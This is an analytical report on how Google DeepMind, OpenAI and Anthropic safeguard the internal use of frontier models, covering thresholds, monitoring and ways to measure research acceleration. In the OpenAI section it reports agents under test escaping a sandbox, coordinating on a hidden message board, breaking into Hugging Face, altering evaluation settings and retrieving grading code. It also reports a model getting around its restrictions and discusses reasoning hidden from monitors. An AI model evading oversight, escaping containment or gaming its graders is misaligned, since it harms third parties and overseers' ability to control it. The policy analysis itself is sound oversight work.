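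In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a researcher at GovAI, an organisation that studies AI governance, welcomes the tracked levels because they deal with risks before these become severe. The researcher also calls the stealth definition vague and says it is unclear which evaluations would decide whether a model has reached it. The framework doesn't settle how strictly Google should read "cannot rule out". On a strict reading, reasonable doubt about a model would be enough to trigger the duty, and many strong models might qualify. Google could wait until a model had evaded oversight in tests if it read the phrase loosely.

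### What counts as high-risk, and who decides

Version 3.0 required deployment safeguards for "large scale internal deployment" of models past a research threshold, but did not define "large scale". Version 3.1 replaced this with "high-risk internal deployment", which its glossary defines as use by Google employees for purposes that could enable severe threat scenarios. The glossary's two examples are building internal security infrastructure and automating machine learning research.

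The new wording is better suited to the danger. Ten agents that can edit training code could do more damage than ten thousand employees who use the same model to draft emails, but a rule about scale would more naturally apply to the employees. The change is incomplete because Google, when assessing the remaining risk from a research model, may still consider that "small-scale and private deployments" can pose substantially less risk than large or public ones. That assumption is reasonable for misuse by customers but poor for agents with privileged access.

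Scale's one advantage is that it is easier to measure. Whether a use is high-risk is a matter of judgement, and many cases will be unclear. Suppose Google gives a coding assistant to all its engineers, including those who train Gemini. At first they ask it to fix small errors. A few months later it is running whole experiments overnight. At some point this has become automation of AI research, but there is no obvious day when anyone would have to reclassify it. It is also unclear where further development ends and internal deployment begins. An agent that produces training data for its own successor could arguably count as either, and only deployment requires the safeguards.

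The "appropriate governance function" makes the decision, but Google doesn't name it. The framework's governance section is one short paragraph that mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews and escalation procedures. The GovAI reviewer objects that it doesn't identify who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. The Future of Life Institute had made a similar complaint. Google also doesn't promise to report its decisions that a use is not high-risk, although those decisions determine whether the duty applies.

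A definition based on permissions would leave less room for judgement. Google could treat a deployment as high-risk whenever the model can change training code, monitors or security systems, or can access the weights. Staff could check this in the company's access records, and an assistant that gained one of these permissions would automatically fall under the rule. The definition would miss some dangerous uses, such as a model without tools that gives subtly bad advice about safety research, so Google would still need some judgement to identify those.

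Google requires deployment safeguards for high-risk internal use only if the model has also crossed a research threshold or the threshold for stealth and situational awareness. It treats hacking as a form of misuse, so a model that crosses only the cyber threshold needs no deployment safeguards inside the company, even if it is building Google's security systems. OpenAI, by contrast, regards strong hacking skills as a reason for concern about internal use. Many models that cross Google's cyber threshold would probably cross the stealth threshold too, but this depends on how Google applies its definition of stealth, which nobody outside the company can yet test.

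### An assessment that can come too late

Google's main assessment of whether a new frontier model has reached a threshold comes before the model's "first external deployment", and the duty to safeguard internal use depends on the result. If researchers use a new model to automate their work for six weeks and Google assesses it in the sixth, Google may learn only then that it should have approved a safety case before they started. No one would necessarily have broken the rule, because Google had not yet found that the model had reached a threshold.

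Google has ways to find out earlier whether a model is dangerous. It manages risk "as appropriate" throughout development and on various checkpoints, and sets alert thresholds with a margin for progress between assessments. After further training, it also checks whether the new version is much more capable than the last one it fully assessed. For the research thresholds, Google can use information about how much its own work has sped up, since it doesn't expect outsiders to put more effort into such research than it does. These measures make it less likely that a dangerous model would go unnoticed for long, but none of them requires anyone to determine whether a model is dangerous before it is used internally.

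The acceleration threshold also has a timing problem. It refers to a model that "has been used" to speed up AI development, with a substantial effect on progress. Google can confirm this only after the model, or at least an earlier version, has done the research. Requiring approval before high-risk use can therefore protect against the next expansion of that use, or against the next model, but not against the first period of acceleration. A threshold based on forecast effects would work better here than one based on past effects, although it would produce more false alarms.

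The simplest fix would be to schedule the main assessment before the first external deployment or the first high-risk internal deployment, whichever comes sooner. Google could run a shorter set of tests before the internal deployment and complete the rest before external release. That would add some delay, but the 24-hour review of Mythos Preview suggests that a first check need not take weeks. Google already allows itself to skip the assessment before a small external release, for example to a few trusted testers, if the governance function accepts the risk.

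### What the Gemini reports show

Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro, which applied version 3.0, shows how much the misuse part depends on the threat from outsiders. To assess weapons risks, Google DeepMind looked for scenarios in which the model could meaningfully help threat actors. It drew on public literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own experts, and described the resulting estimates of harm as highly uncertain. This method can show how dangerous it would be to offer a model to outsiders, but it reveals little about what an agent might do to Google's code.

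A later model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the Critical Capability Level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. Even if the model had reached that level, Google would have needed deployment safeguards only for external use.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) treated loss of control separately from misuse and assessed the model against both critical and tracked levels. Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though some components of the research were becoming automated while humans remained involved. On those findings, Argon falls short of the acceleration and automation thresholds, so any duty to apply deployment safeguards to its internal use would have to come from the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. This lighter trigger therefore matters more in practice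 than its place in the framework suggests, which makes its vague definition and its exception for well-behaved models more serious problems.

Argon was Google's most powerful model only briefly. On 28 October, four weeks after its limited release, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented a successor as Google's strongest model, with particular strengths in cybersecurity and long tasks. Google was presumably already training or using some version of Carbon when it released Argon. When models follow each other this quickly, a report published at release may describe a system that the company's own researchers are about to replace. This makes the missing internal date more important, because the model doing the most privileged work may be one that Google has yet to assess.

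### Why some misuse safeguards still belong inside

Google's exemption of internal deployment from misuse safeguards would be hard to defend if employees or stolen accounts were a likely source of attacks. Version 3.0 required deployment safeguards for misuse only for external deployment, "not further development", without naming internal deployment. Version 3.1 explicitly excludes internal deployment, on the grounds that Google currently considers baseline controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, effective against insider misuse. Google will continue to monitor the risk but considers additional safeguards unnecessary for now.

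This is probably right for most employees, since few of them resemble the novice in the weapons scenario. But an intruder who logs in with a stolen employee account benefits from the background check that the real employee passed, and may get access to a model that is unavailable outside the company. Filters could still block that intruder's questions about weapons, because they examine the request itself. Stolen accounts are also a risk with Google's vetted defenders outside the company, whose access Kovacs describes as free of guardrails, because Google again relies on knowing who the user is.

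Elsewhere in the same document, Google raised the security level for the misuse thresholds from 2 to 2+, partly because of the risk from insiders. Better security can stop an employee from copying the weights, but the same employee could still query the model for weeks. One of the arguments Google allows for lighter safeguards on an external release is that similar models with weaker protections are already public. That argument doesn't apply to an internal model that is well ahead of any model outside the company.

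A sensible compromise would be to give most staff a version with refusals and filters by default and to grant exemptions to named people for a limited time. xAI reported a similar restriction on helpful-only models in 2025. Security engineers and biologists would lose some time to false alarms. The filters might not be ready in the first weeks, in which case Google would have to limit the model to a smaller group until they were. Google has to build these filters for release anyway, so the additional work should be modest. Exemptions for agents would need the same limits, because otherwise an intruder could get an exempt agent to ask the dangerous question for them.

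## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the Astra models

Unlike Google, OpenAI treats strong hacking ability as a reason to restrict a model inside the company as well as outside it. This rule faced its first serious test in the summer of 2026, when agents under evaluation broke into another company's systems and a new model, Astra, approached the highest danger level in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. The framework's second version, dated 15 April 2025, was then in force.

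### Safeguards at High and at Critical

The framework covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High makes an existing danger significantly worse, for instance by automating cyberattacks that otherwise need skilled people. A model at Critical creates a new kind of danger, for instance by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

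OpenAI must have safeguards before it deploys a High model, and must keep the model secure while developing it. A model that is Critical, or that OpenAI forecasts will become Critical, needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In principle, the forecast trigger comes earlier than Google's acceleration threshold, which depends on what a model has already done.

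As of 2025, OpenAI had described in detail the safeguards and security a High model might need, but had no such standard for a Critical model. The framework therefore requires the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified that standard.

| Threshold | During development | Before large-scale internal deployment | Before external deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry, High | Security controls | No specific safeguards | Safeguards against misuse |
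| Cybersecurity, High | Security controls | Safeguards against misalignment | Safeguards against misuse |
| Self-improvement, High | Security controls | No specific safeguards | No specific safeguards |
| Any category, Critical | Halt until a Critical standard exists, then meet it | Already required | Already required |

Before a deployment that the framework covers, staff run automated tests and summarise the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group uses the report to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, a Safeguards Report lists the ways the model could cause severe harm and the evidence that safeguards would prevent each one. When OpenAI announced the new framework, it said these reports would guide its deployment decisions. The company's leadership makes the final decision, though the board can reverse it.

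### Whether "deployment" includes internal use

The High rule depends on the word "deployment", which the framework never defines, but the text indicates that it includes internal use. The framework requires safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" of a model that is High in cybersecurity, and its examples of covered deployments include significant agents "deployed only internally". If the word meant only release, the High rule would require nothing but security inside the company. OpenAI should therefore test such agents before staff use them.

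The framework still covers internal use unevenly. It covers an internal agent only if the agent represents a "substantial increase in the capability frontier". Otherwise, it mainly covers models that OpenAI plans to release, and it doesn't clearly require testing them before their first internal use. OpenAI can bring an earlier checkpoint under the framework if it forecasts a severe risk before release, and the Safety Advisory Group decides doubtful cases. The framework gives no number for "large-scale", a phrase Google has since dropped from its own rule. A team could run a few dozen agents with access to training code and reasonably argue that the rule on misalignment did not apply.

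When the Future of Life Institute asked about internal use in 2025, OpenAI cited only the Critical threshold. It may have left out its rule on large-scale internal deployment because the rule did not yet apply to any of its models. OpenAI did not deploy a model it treated as High in cybersecurity until February 2026.

The framework also gives OpenAI a lot of choice about safeguards against misalignment. For each plausible route to severe harm, the company needs at least one of five arguments: that the model can't act on its own, that it has good values, that it reliably follows instructions, that people and other AI systems would catch a harmful action, or that the model lacks the access to carry one out. A strong enough sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) could therefore justify running a model without a monitor, but in July 2026 a sandbox failed while no monitor was running.

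### What High requires for self-improvement

Self-improvement is the category closest to the concern that models will help build their successors. A model reaches High when it is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineering assistant. The framework's only specific requirements at this level are security controls, including limits on who can access the model, round-the-clock monitoring of security logs, outside audits, and approval by more than one person for changes to critical infrastructure.

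Most of these controls protect the model from theft. Some would also restrain a research agent by requiring several people to approve any change to critical infrastructure. But these requirements do not require OpenAI to test the agent's alignment or monitor its work. OpenAI describes the threshold as a time to prepare. By then, it should have made significant progress on the much larger investments in safety research, operations and security that it expects to need at Critical.

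Two other provisions might fill the gap. The framework's general rule requires every High model to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deployment, and a strict reader could apply this to self-improvement too. The framework also lists abilities that OpenAI is still studying, including long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long attack without human direction. If a model has that ability and is also High in any tracked category, OpenAI suggests a safeguards report on misalignment. A good research agent would probably qualify. However, OpenAI calls this only a "potential response" and leaves for later how it should affect internal deployment. A manager who followed only the specific requirements could give a High research model to every researcher as soon as the security was good enough.

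### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI had two problems with models inside the company in July 2026. In the milder one, a model built to work for long stretches sometimes got around its restrictions during internal use. OpenAI built a monitor that follows the whole session, not just single actions, and can pause the work and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, praised OpenAI for pausing internal deployment and publishing the details. But he did not accept monitoring as a medium- or long-term answer for models that keep trying to escape their restrictions and are getting better at it.

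In the other case, agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to want mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test, rather than to steal the answers. According to an OpenAI account that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (November 2026), on 19 July five agents also ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

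The motive METR describes is closer to the recklessness of early Mythos Preview versions than to a long-term plan against the developer. The behavior was still dangerous, and its victim was another company that had no part in the test. The incident is a clear example of METR's early 2025 argument that models could harm the public before release.

OpenAI learned of the break-in a week after it happened, Fortune (2026) reported on 1 September. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that no monitor was running on the model. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and its largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and had not monitored some other uses of models with tools.

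The framework has a similar gap. OpenAI tests a model to find out whether it has crossed a threshold, so the test normally comes before the deployment that requires safeguards. But a hacking test can be riskier than ordinary use, because testers give the model tools, ask it to attack something, and use a version that rarely refuses. Apollo Research's proposal to run dangerous-capability tests before staff get access has the same problem, since testers need strong containment and monitoring before they know how capable the model is.

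Based on retrospective tests, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. If so, the company already had adequate safeguards and failed to use them in internal tests, which is strong evidence for applying existing safeguards earlier. But the evidence comes from OpenAI's own tests, and not all product safeguards could carry over to internal use. Monitoring and network restrictions could, but refusals would defeat the purpose of a hacking test.

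California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times report *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026), the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI has called the break-in a "warning shot". Its public explanations could help either side. Pachocki's account could help OpenAI because it suggests that the company did not expect the model to be capable of the break-in, while the retrospective tests could help the state because they suggest that OpenAI already had the means to prevent it.

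OpenAI also supports a legal duty to disclose such incidents. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, writes that developers should have to notify victims promptly in writing when a model gets past another organisation's security during development or testing and reaches protected systems or data. Maundrill (2026), in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, links to a report that another developer's model, Anthropic's Claude, had also escaped testing and breached three companies.

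### Astra and the August pause

Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face incident. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from several days of test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the model. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation. Earlier that week, OpenAI staff had said at a security conference that the company was slowing its testing while it improved security, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

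Ideally, the framework's forecasting rule would have led OpenAI to act before it had the test results. The announcement mentions only recent results, and the company had to pause work that was already under way. But OpenAI imposed the restrictions once it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, almost four weeks before it formally designated the model as Critical.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while staff trained smaller models to check their behaviour and the safeguards. OpenAI also required stronger sandboxes for code written by models and kept riskier work off the internet. It designed the network so that a break-in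 at one point would not by itself give a model access to the internet or to other internal networks.

In the new monitoring system, classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text a model produces at each step. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system surfaces a concern. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work. This is a sensible default because nobody has to prove that the model is dangerous before stopping it.

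OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute used to run the monitored models. The figure does not refer to all of OpenAI's computing power, although Constantin calls it a fifth of the machine. OpenAI requires the monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that it had assessed as High in cybersecurity. For Astra, the requirement covers any use with tools.

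The classifiers also make OpenAI less dependent on a model's written reasoning, because a model that learned to write harmless-looking reasoning might still show signs of trouble in its internal activity. It is unclear how well the classifiers would detect this, and Mowshowitz's objection to relying on monitoring in the long run still applies.

Fortune (2026) reported on 18 August that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests it may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its cyber capabilities. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident. However, it later said it had paused training after the incident to strengthen its infrastructure, and a spokesperson told Fortune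 that "everything was paused after Hugging Face". The Astra finding clearly led to the additional rules for Astra, but the threshold alone doesn't explain the two-week pause.

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. Four days later, *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) designated Astra as the company's first Critical model. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark for developing attacks from known flaws. In expert-led tests, it had also found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient for release, with access to the most advanced cyber capabilities limited at first to a small group of testers.

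It is debatable whether OpenAI followed its own rule. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified a Critical standard, but OpenAI stopped only some work and continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls. In its defence, OpenAI had not yet confirmed that Astra was Critical, and it had defined new requirements for training and release by the time it did. The framework also doesn't require OpenAI to publish the standard. But without a published standard, outsiders can't tell which requirements a Critical model has to meet, or whether the run that resumed on 28 August met them.

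OpenAI also tested whether Astra would repeat the July incident. It took the hardest tasks from the same cyber evaluation and gave models a chance to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. The difference is encouraging, but Astra may have recognised that it was being tested, so the result shouldn't justify less monitoring. OpenAI kept the monitors and describes them as a second layer of defence.

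### From an alignment check to a three-stage policy

Besides monitoring, OpenAI introduced what Lehane calls a "mandatory alignment-evaluation gate before broader internal deployment" of Astra. This is the same basic idea as Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview. Lehane doesn't specify the tests, the score a model needs or who decides whether it has passed. The word "broader" implies that some people use the model before the evaluation, so the gate can't protect against harm during early research.

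On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided safeguards into research, internal deployment and external deployment stages. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had already proposed that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

In the research stage, OpenAI trains models in sandboxes without an internet connection, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. The work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For research workloads, the company can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The automatic stop matters more than the 35-second limit because people may take much longer to give the order. If the August targets still apply, an alert could take 30 minutes and the decision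 another 30.

Internal deployment requires alignment tests and close monitoring of the model. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors all internal uses that involve tools, and that the July incident showed isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI could have argued that a good enough sandbox was sufficient protection against misalignment. The new policy combines sandboxes with monitoring, which is safer because the two are unlikely to fail in the same way.

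Before external deployment, OpenAI has to protect against both misuse and misalignment at scale. Astra, for example, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests that tried to get round its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and separate classifiers look for misuse that gets past the refusals. Another monitor can stop unauthorised actions by the model itself. If it pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may have to review the action before the work continues. In other products, the task stops. OpenAI says this monitor resembles the one it uses internally, so in this case an internal safeguard also served as a model for the public one.

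A rule based on tools is easier to apply than one based on "large-scale" deployment, because staff can usually determine whether a model has tools, and the answer doesn't depend on how many people use it or whether it has reached a threshold. The rule also covers the AI research agents for which the High self-improvement threshold requires only security controls. Like a definition based on permissions, it would miss bad advice from a model without tools, so OpenAI also needs the alignment tests.

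### Rules that are still outside the framework

Version 2 says OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. On 18 August, the company said it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", and promised to revise the framework. No successor to version 2 appears to have come out by early December 2026, three months after OpenAI designated Astra Critical.

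OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices meet new laws. It explicitly covers risks from the development, storage and use of models as well as deployment, including single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. That threshold is much lower than the thousands of deaths in the Preparedness Framework. But OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation for how it manages the most serious risks, so the new document doesn't replace the missing revision.

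Until a revision appears, many of the strictest rules on internal use exist only in company announcements. Changes to the framework go through a formal process, in which the Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposal and makes a recommendation, but OpenAI could presumably relax a monitoring rule announced in a blog post without that process. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, which the company denies.

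A revision should also correct the order in which the framework's thresholds take effect. The strict rules of 2026 came from the cybersecurity category, partly because its High threshold already covered misalignment inside the company and its Critical threshold was the first Critical threshold that a model reached. A research model with ordinary hacking skills could have reached High in self-improvement without triggering any specific duty to monitor it. Lehane writes that AI is already accelerating parts of OpenAI's research and that agents can do some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days. The simplest correction would be to add alignment tests and monitoring to the High self-improvement requirements and apply those requirements to training and evaluation as well as deployment.

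Outsiders may soon be able to check more of this. On 16 November, the day California sued, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would begin assessing OpenAI's alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. They could find out whether the monitors cover every internal use that involves tools, including the kind of evaluation that went wrong in July.

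## Anthropic's test for AI research acceleration

Research ability is the most natural trigger for duties on internal use, because staff have reason to give a model more work and wider permissions as it gets better at research. It is also unusually hard to measure. A developer can test whether a model helps with weapons by comparing novices who have the model with novices who don't. Measuring how much AI has accelerated the developer's own research would require a comparison with the same company without AI, which doesn't exist.

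Anthropic has the most detailed threshold of this kind, and in November 2026 it decided that it had crossed it.

### Two ways to cross the threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was still current when the company made that decision. For now, Anthropic tests only for automation of AI research, although the threshold also mentions fields such as energy and weapons development. It considers AI research easier to assess, and thinks faster AI progress could quickly lead to all the other threats in the policy.

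Either of two findings is enough to meet Anthropic's test. One is that its models could fully replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning no more than five times what those employees cost.

The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Anthropic has to observe or expect AI capabilities improving at double the rate it would expect without significant AI help. The new rate also has to be double the fastest Anthropic has seen without such help over at least three model generations. Automation, as opposed to more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. Finally, progress must seem likely to accelerate further if the trend continues.

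Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, a developer normally triples its training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, a ninefold gain in "effective" compute. At double the rate, the yearly gain is 9 × 9 = 81-fold, not 18-fold. If the normal yearly gain is *g* and the actual gain is *G*, the acceleration is ln *G* / ln *g*.

In the same example, if training compute still grows threefold, AI would have to triple the pace of algorithmic progress for total progress to double. Better algorithms would have to supply the other 27-fold gain, which equals three of the old threefold gains (3 × 3 × 3).

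Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that progress speeds up less than researchers' labour does, because they also need compute for experiments. If labour and compute matter equally, the pace of algorithmic progress grows only with the square root of labour, so tripling the pace takes nine times the labour. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its study of Anthropic, estimates that it takes four to nine times the labour. This may rise to about ten times after several months of faster progress, because the easy ideas run out sooner. A company's researchers could therefore be working three times as fast as before without crossing the threshold, so a rule on internal use that relied on it would take effect late.

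### How the wording changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set two thresholds for AI research and an earlier checkpoint, which was the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. The lower threshold, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher. If a model reached it, the policy required stronger security and an affirmative safety argument about misalignment.

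The higher threshold, AI R&D-5, was a dramatic acceleration, which Anthropic quantified as roughly 1,000-fold growth in effective training compute in one year. That is about two years of growth in one (35 × 35) at the 35-fold annual rate Anthropic estimated for 2018 to early 2024. The estimate multiplied 4.2-fold growth from more compute, 2.8-fold from better algorithms and 3-fold from improvements made after the main training run.

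In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower threshold, but found that it was increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence and that the assessments were more subjective than it would have liked. Two weeks later it replaced the policy with version 3.0, which referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either AI progress or researchers' productivity. Version 3.1, released in April, specified AI progress. Anthropic called the change a clarification, but on Cotra's figures the two readings differ greatly, since researchers would have to become several times as productive to double progress.

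Version 3.4 also addressed the case where good ideas become so scarce that the rate of progress would halve, but AI restores it to its old level. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because progress might simply continue at a constant rate. The decision is reasonable for Anthropic's purpose, which is to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI faster and faster.

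It is less so for internal use. In this example, models would be doing a great deal of the company's research and could sabotage it, but the research threshold would not apply. Anthropic covers sabotage under a separate threshold, for models that it relies on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. Models can meet that threshold long before research speeds up.

Version 3.4 no longer has the checkpoint or the threshold for an entry-level researcher. In that version, Anthropic acknowledges that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding safeguards, might be sensible. Anthropic had two such thresholds in 2025, the checkpoint and the entry-level one, though it eventually could no longer measure the entry-level one well.

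### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's levels on the same scale

A model reaches OpenAI's High level for self-improvement when it gives every researcher the equivalent of a strong engineering assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. At the Critical level, AI research is fully automated. OpenAI would recognise this by either of two indicators. The leading indicator is a superhuman research agent. The lagging indicator is a generational improvement, such as that from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

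Google DeepMind does not quantify the "substantially" faster progress in its acceleration level. Its first framework, from May 2024, gave doubling the pace of algorithmic progress as an example. That is a smaller acceleration than Anthropic's doubling, because growth in compute stays the same. If compute and algorithms each normally contribute threefold growth, doubling the algorithmic pace would raise growth in effective compute from ninefold to 27-fold over the same period, which is 1.5 times the normal pace.

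For full automation, the main difference is that Google's level requires models to cost about the same as people. Models that could replace all the staff at three times the cost would cross Anthropic's threshold but not Google's.

The table puts the levels on one scale, where 1 is the normal pace of overall AI progress. The figure for OpenAI's High level is illustrative and assumes that each assistant doubles a researcher's labour, that algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, and that compute and algorithms normally contribute equally.

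| Threshold | What the company has to measure | Pace of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Help to each researcher | About 1.2 (illustration) |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Overall progress against the past | No number; 1.5 on the 2024 example |
| Anthropic, acceleration | Overall progress against a rate without AI | 2 |
| OpenAI, Critical (lagging indicator) | Time needed for a model generation | 5 |
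| Anthropic, replacement of all researchers | Ability and cost | None stated |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Ability and cost | None stated |

The companies use different baselines, so the comparison is rough, but the gap between Anthropic's twofold threshold and OpenAI's fivefold one is too large for the baselines alone to explain. In Anthropic's example, a year of progress at the normal pace brings a ninefold gain, so a year at five times that pace would bring a gain of about 59,000-fold. OpenAI has no research threshold between High and Critical, so a company could pass Anthropic's threshold and accelerate much more before OpenAI's strictest research rule applied.

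### Why a share of the work is not a speed-up

Developers usually publish figures on how much work AI does, which are easier to collect. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

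Suppose that this 26% used to take up 26% of researchers' time, that AI cut that time to zero, and that nothing else changed. A 100-day project would then take 74 days, a speed-up of 1/0.74, or about 1.35, in labour alone. On the table's assumptions, algorithmic progress would be 1.16 times as fast and overall progress 1.08 times as fast, far less than a doubling.

The effect could be much larger, because Claude also helps with work that it doesn't lead. If it halved the time for the other 74%, labour would go 2.7 times as fast. The effect could also be smaller, since agents may do work that nobody would otherwise have bothered with, and people have to check the results. A share of 26% is therefore compatible with almost any acceleration. It is better evidence of how exposed Anthropic would be if Claude had hidden aims, because Claude would be leading about a quarter of the company's research.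 That share rose from under 1% in six months.

Figures on code are even harder to interpret. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (Infobae, October 2026) cites a securities filing for the share in its title and for daily code per engineer in the third quarter, which was over 45 times the 2024 level. For the second quarter, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had put the amount of code a typical engineer merged each day at eight times the 2024 level. Anthropic said even this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Unless code was counted differently for the two quarters, output per engineer rose more than fivefold in one quarter, and it is hard to believe that productivity rose as much.

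### Trials of developers and of experiment choice

Randomised trials come closest to showing how the company would perform without AI. METR's first trial of developer productivity, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), was small but careful. It recruited 16 developers for 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI.

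The tools are long out of date, and maintaining a familiar open-source project is different from AI research. The gap between how much people believed AI helped them and its measured effect matters more now than the slowdown, because companies still rely on asking staff how much AI helps them.

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026) reports the results of METR's second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI than without it, though the plausible range ran from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less time, and the range again included no effect.

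METR did not trust these numbers, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks from the trial that they didn't want to do without AI. These were probably the tasks where AI helps most, so the trial probably understated the speed-up. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) lists the new data under its work on assessing research acceleration. The experience also suggests that the method is becoming unworkable, because there is no control group once people refuse to work without AI.

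If staff get its newest model in stages anyway, a developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI could still randomise which teams get it first and compare their progress with that of the teams still waiting over a few weeks. This would measure the gain over the previous model, which is more relevant to deciding whether to widen access.

Cotra's calculation has two inputs, labour and compute for experiments. A model that chooses experiments well gets more from the same compute. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested this skill on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them so that differences in programming skill would not affect the results. Compared with the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts, Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently. Models' efficiency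 has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

This is strong evidence against the hope that poor judgement about experiments will hold back automated research. But the model did not choose the eight problems, and much of a research leader's skill is deciding which problem deserves a month of the company's compute. The study also measures what a model can do when asked, not how often Anthropic's researchers let Claude choose. It is more useful than any figure on code as a test that a developer could run before giving staff access.

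### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

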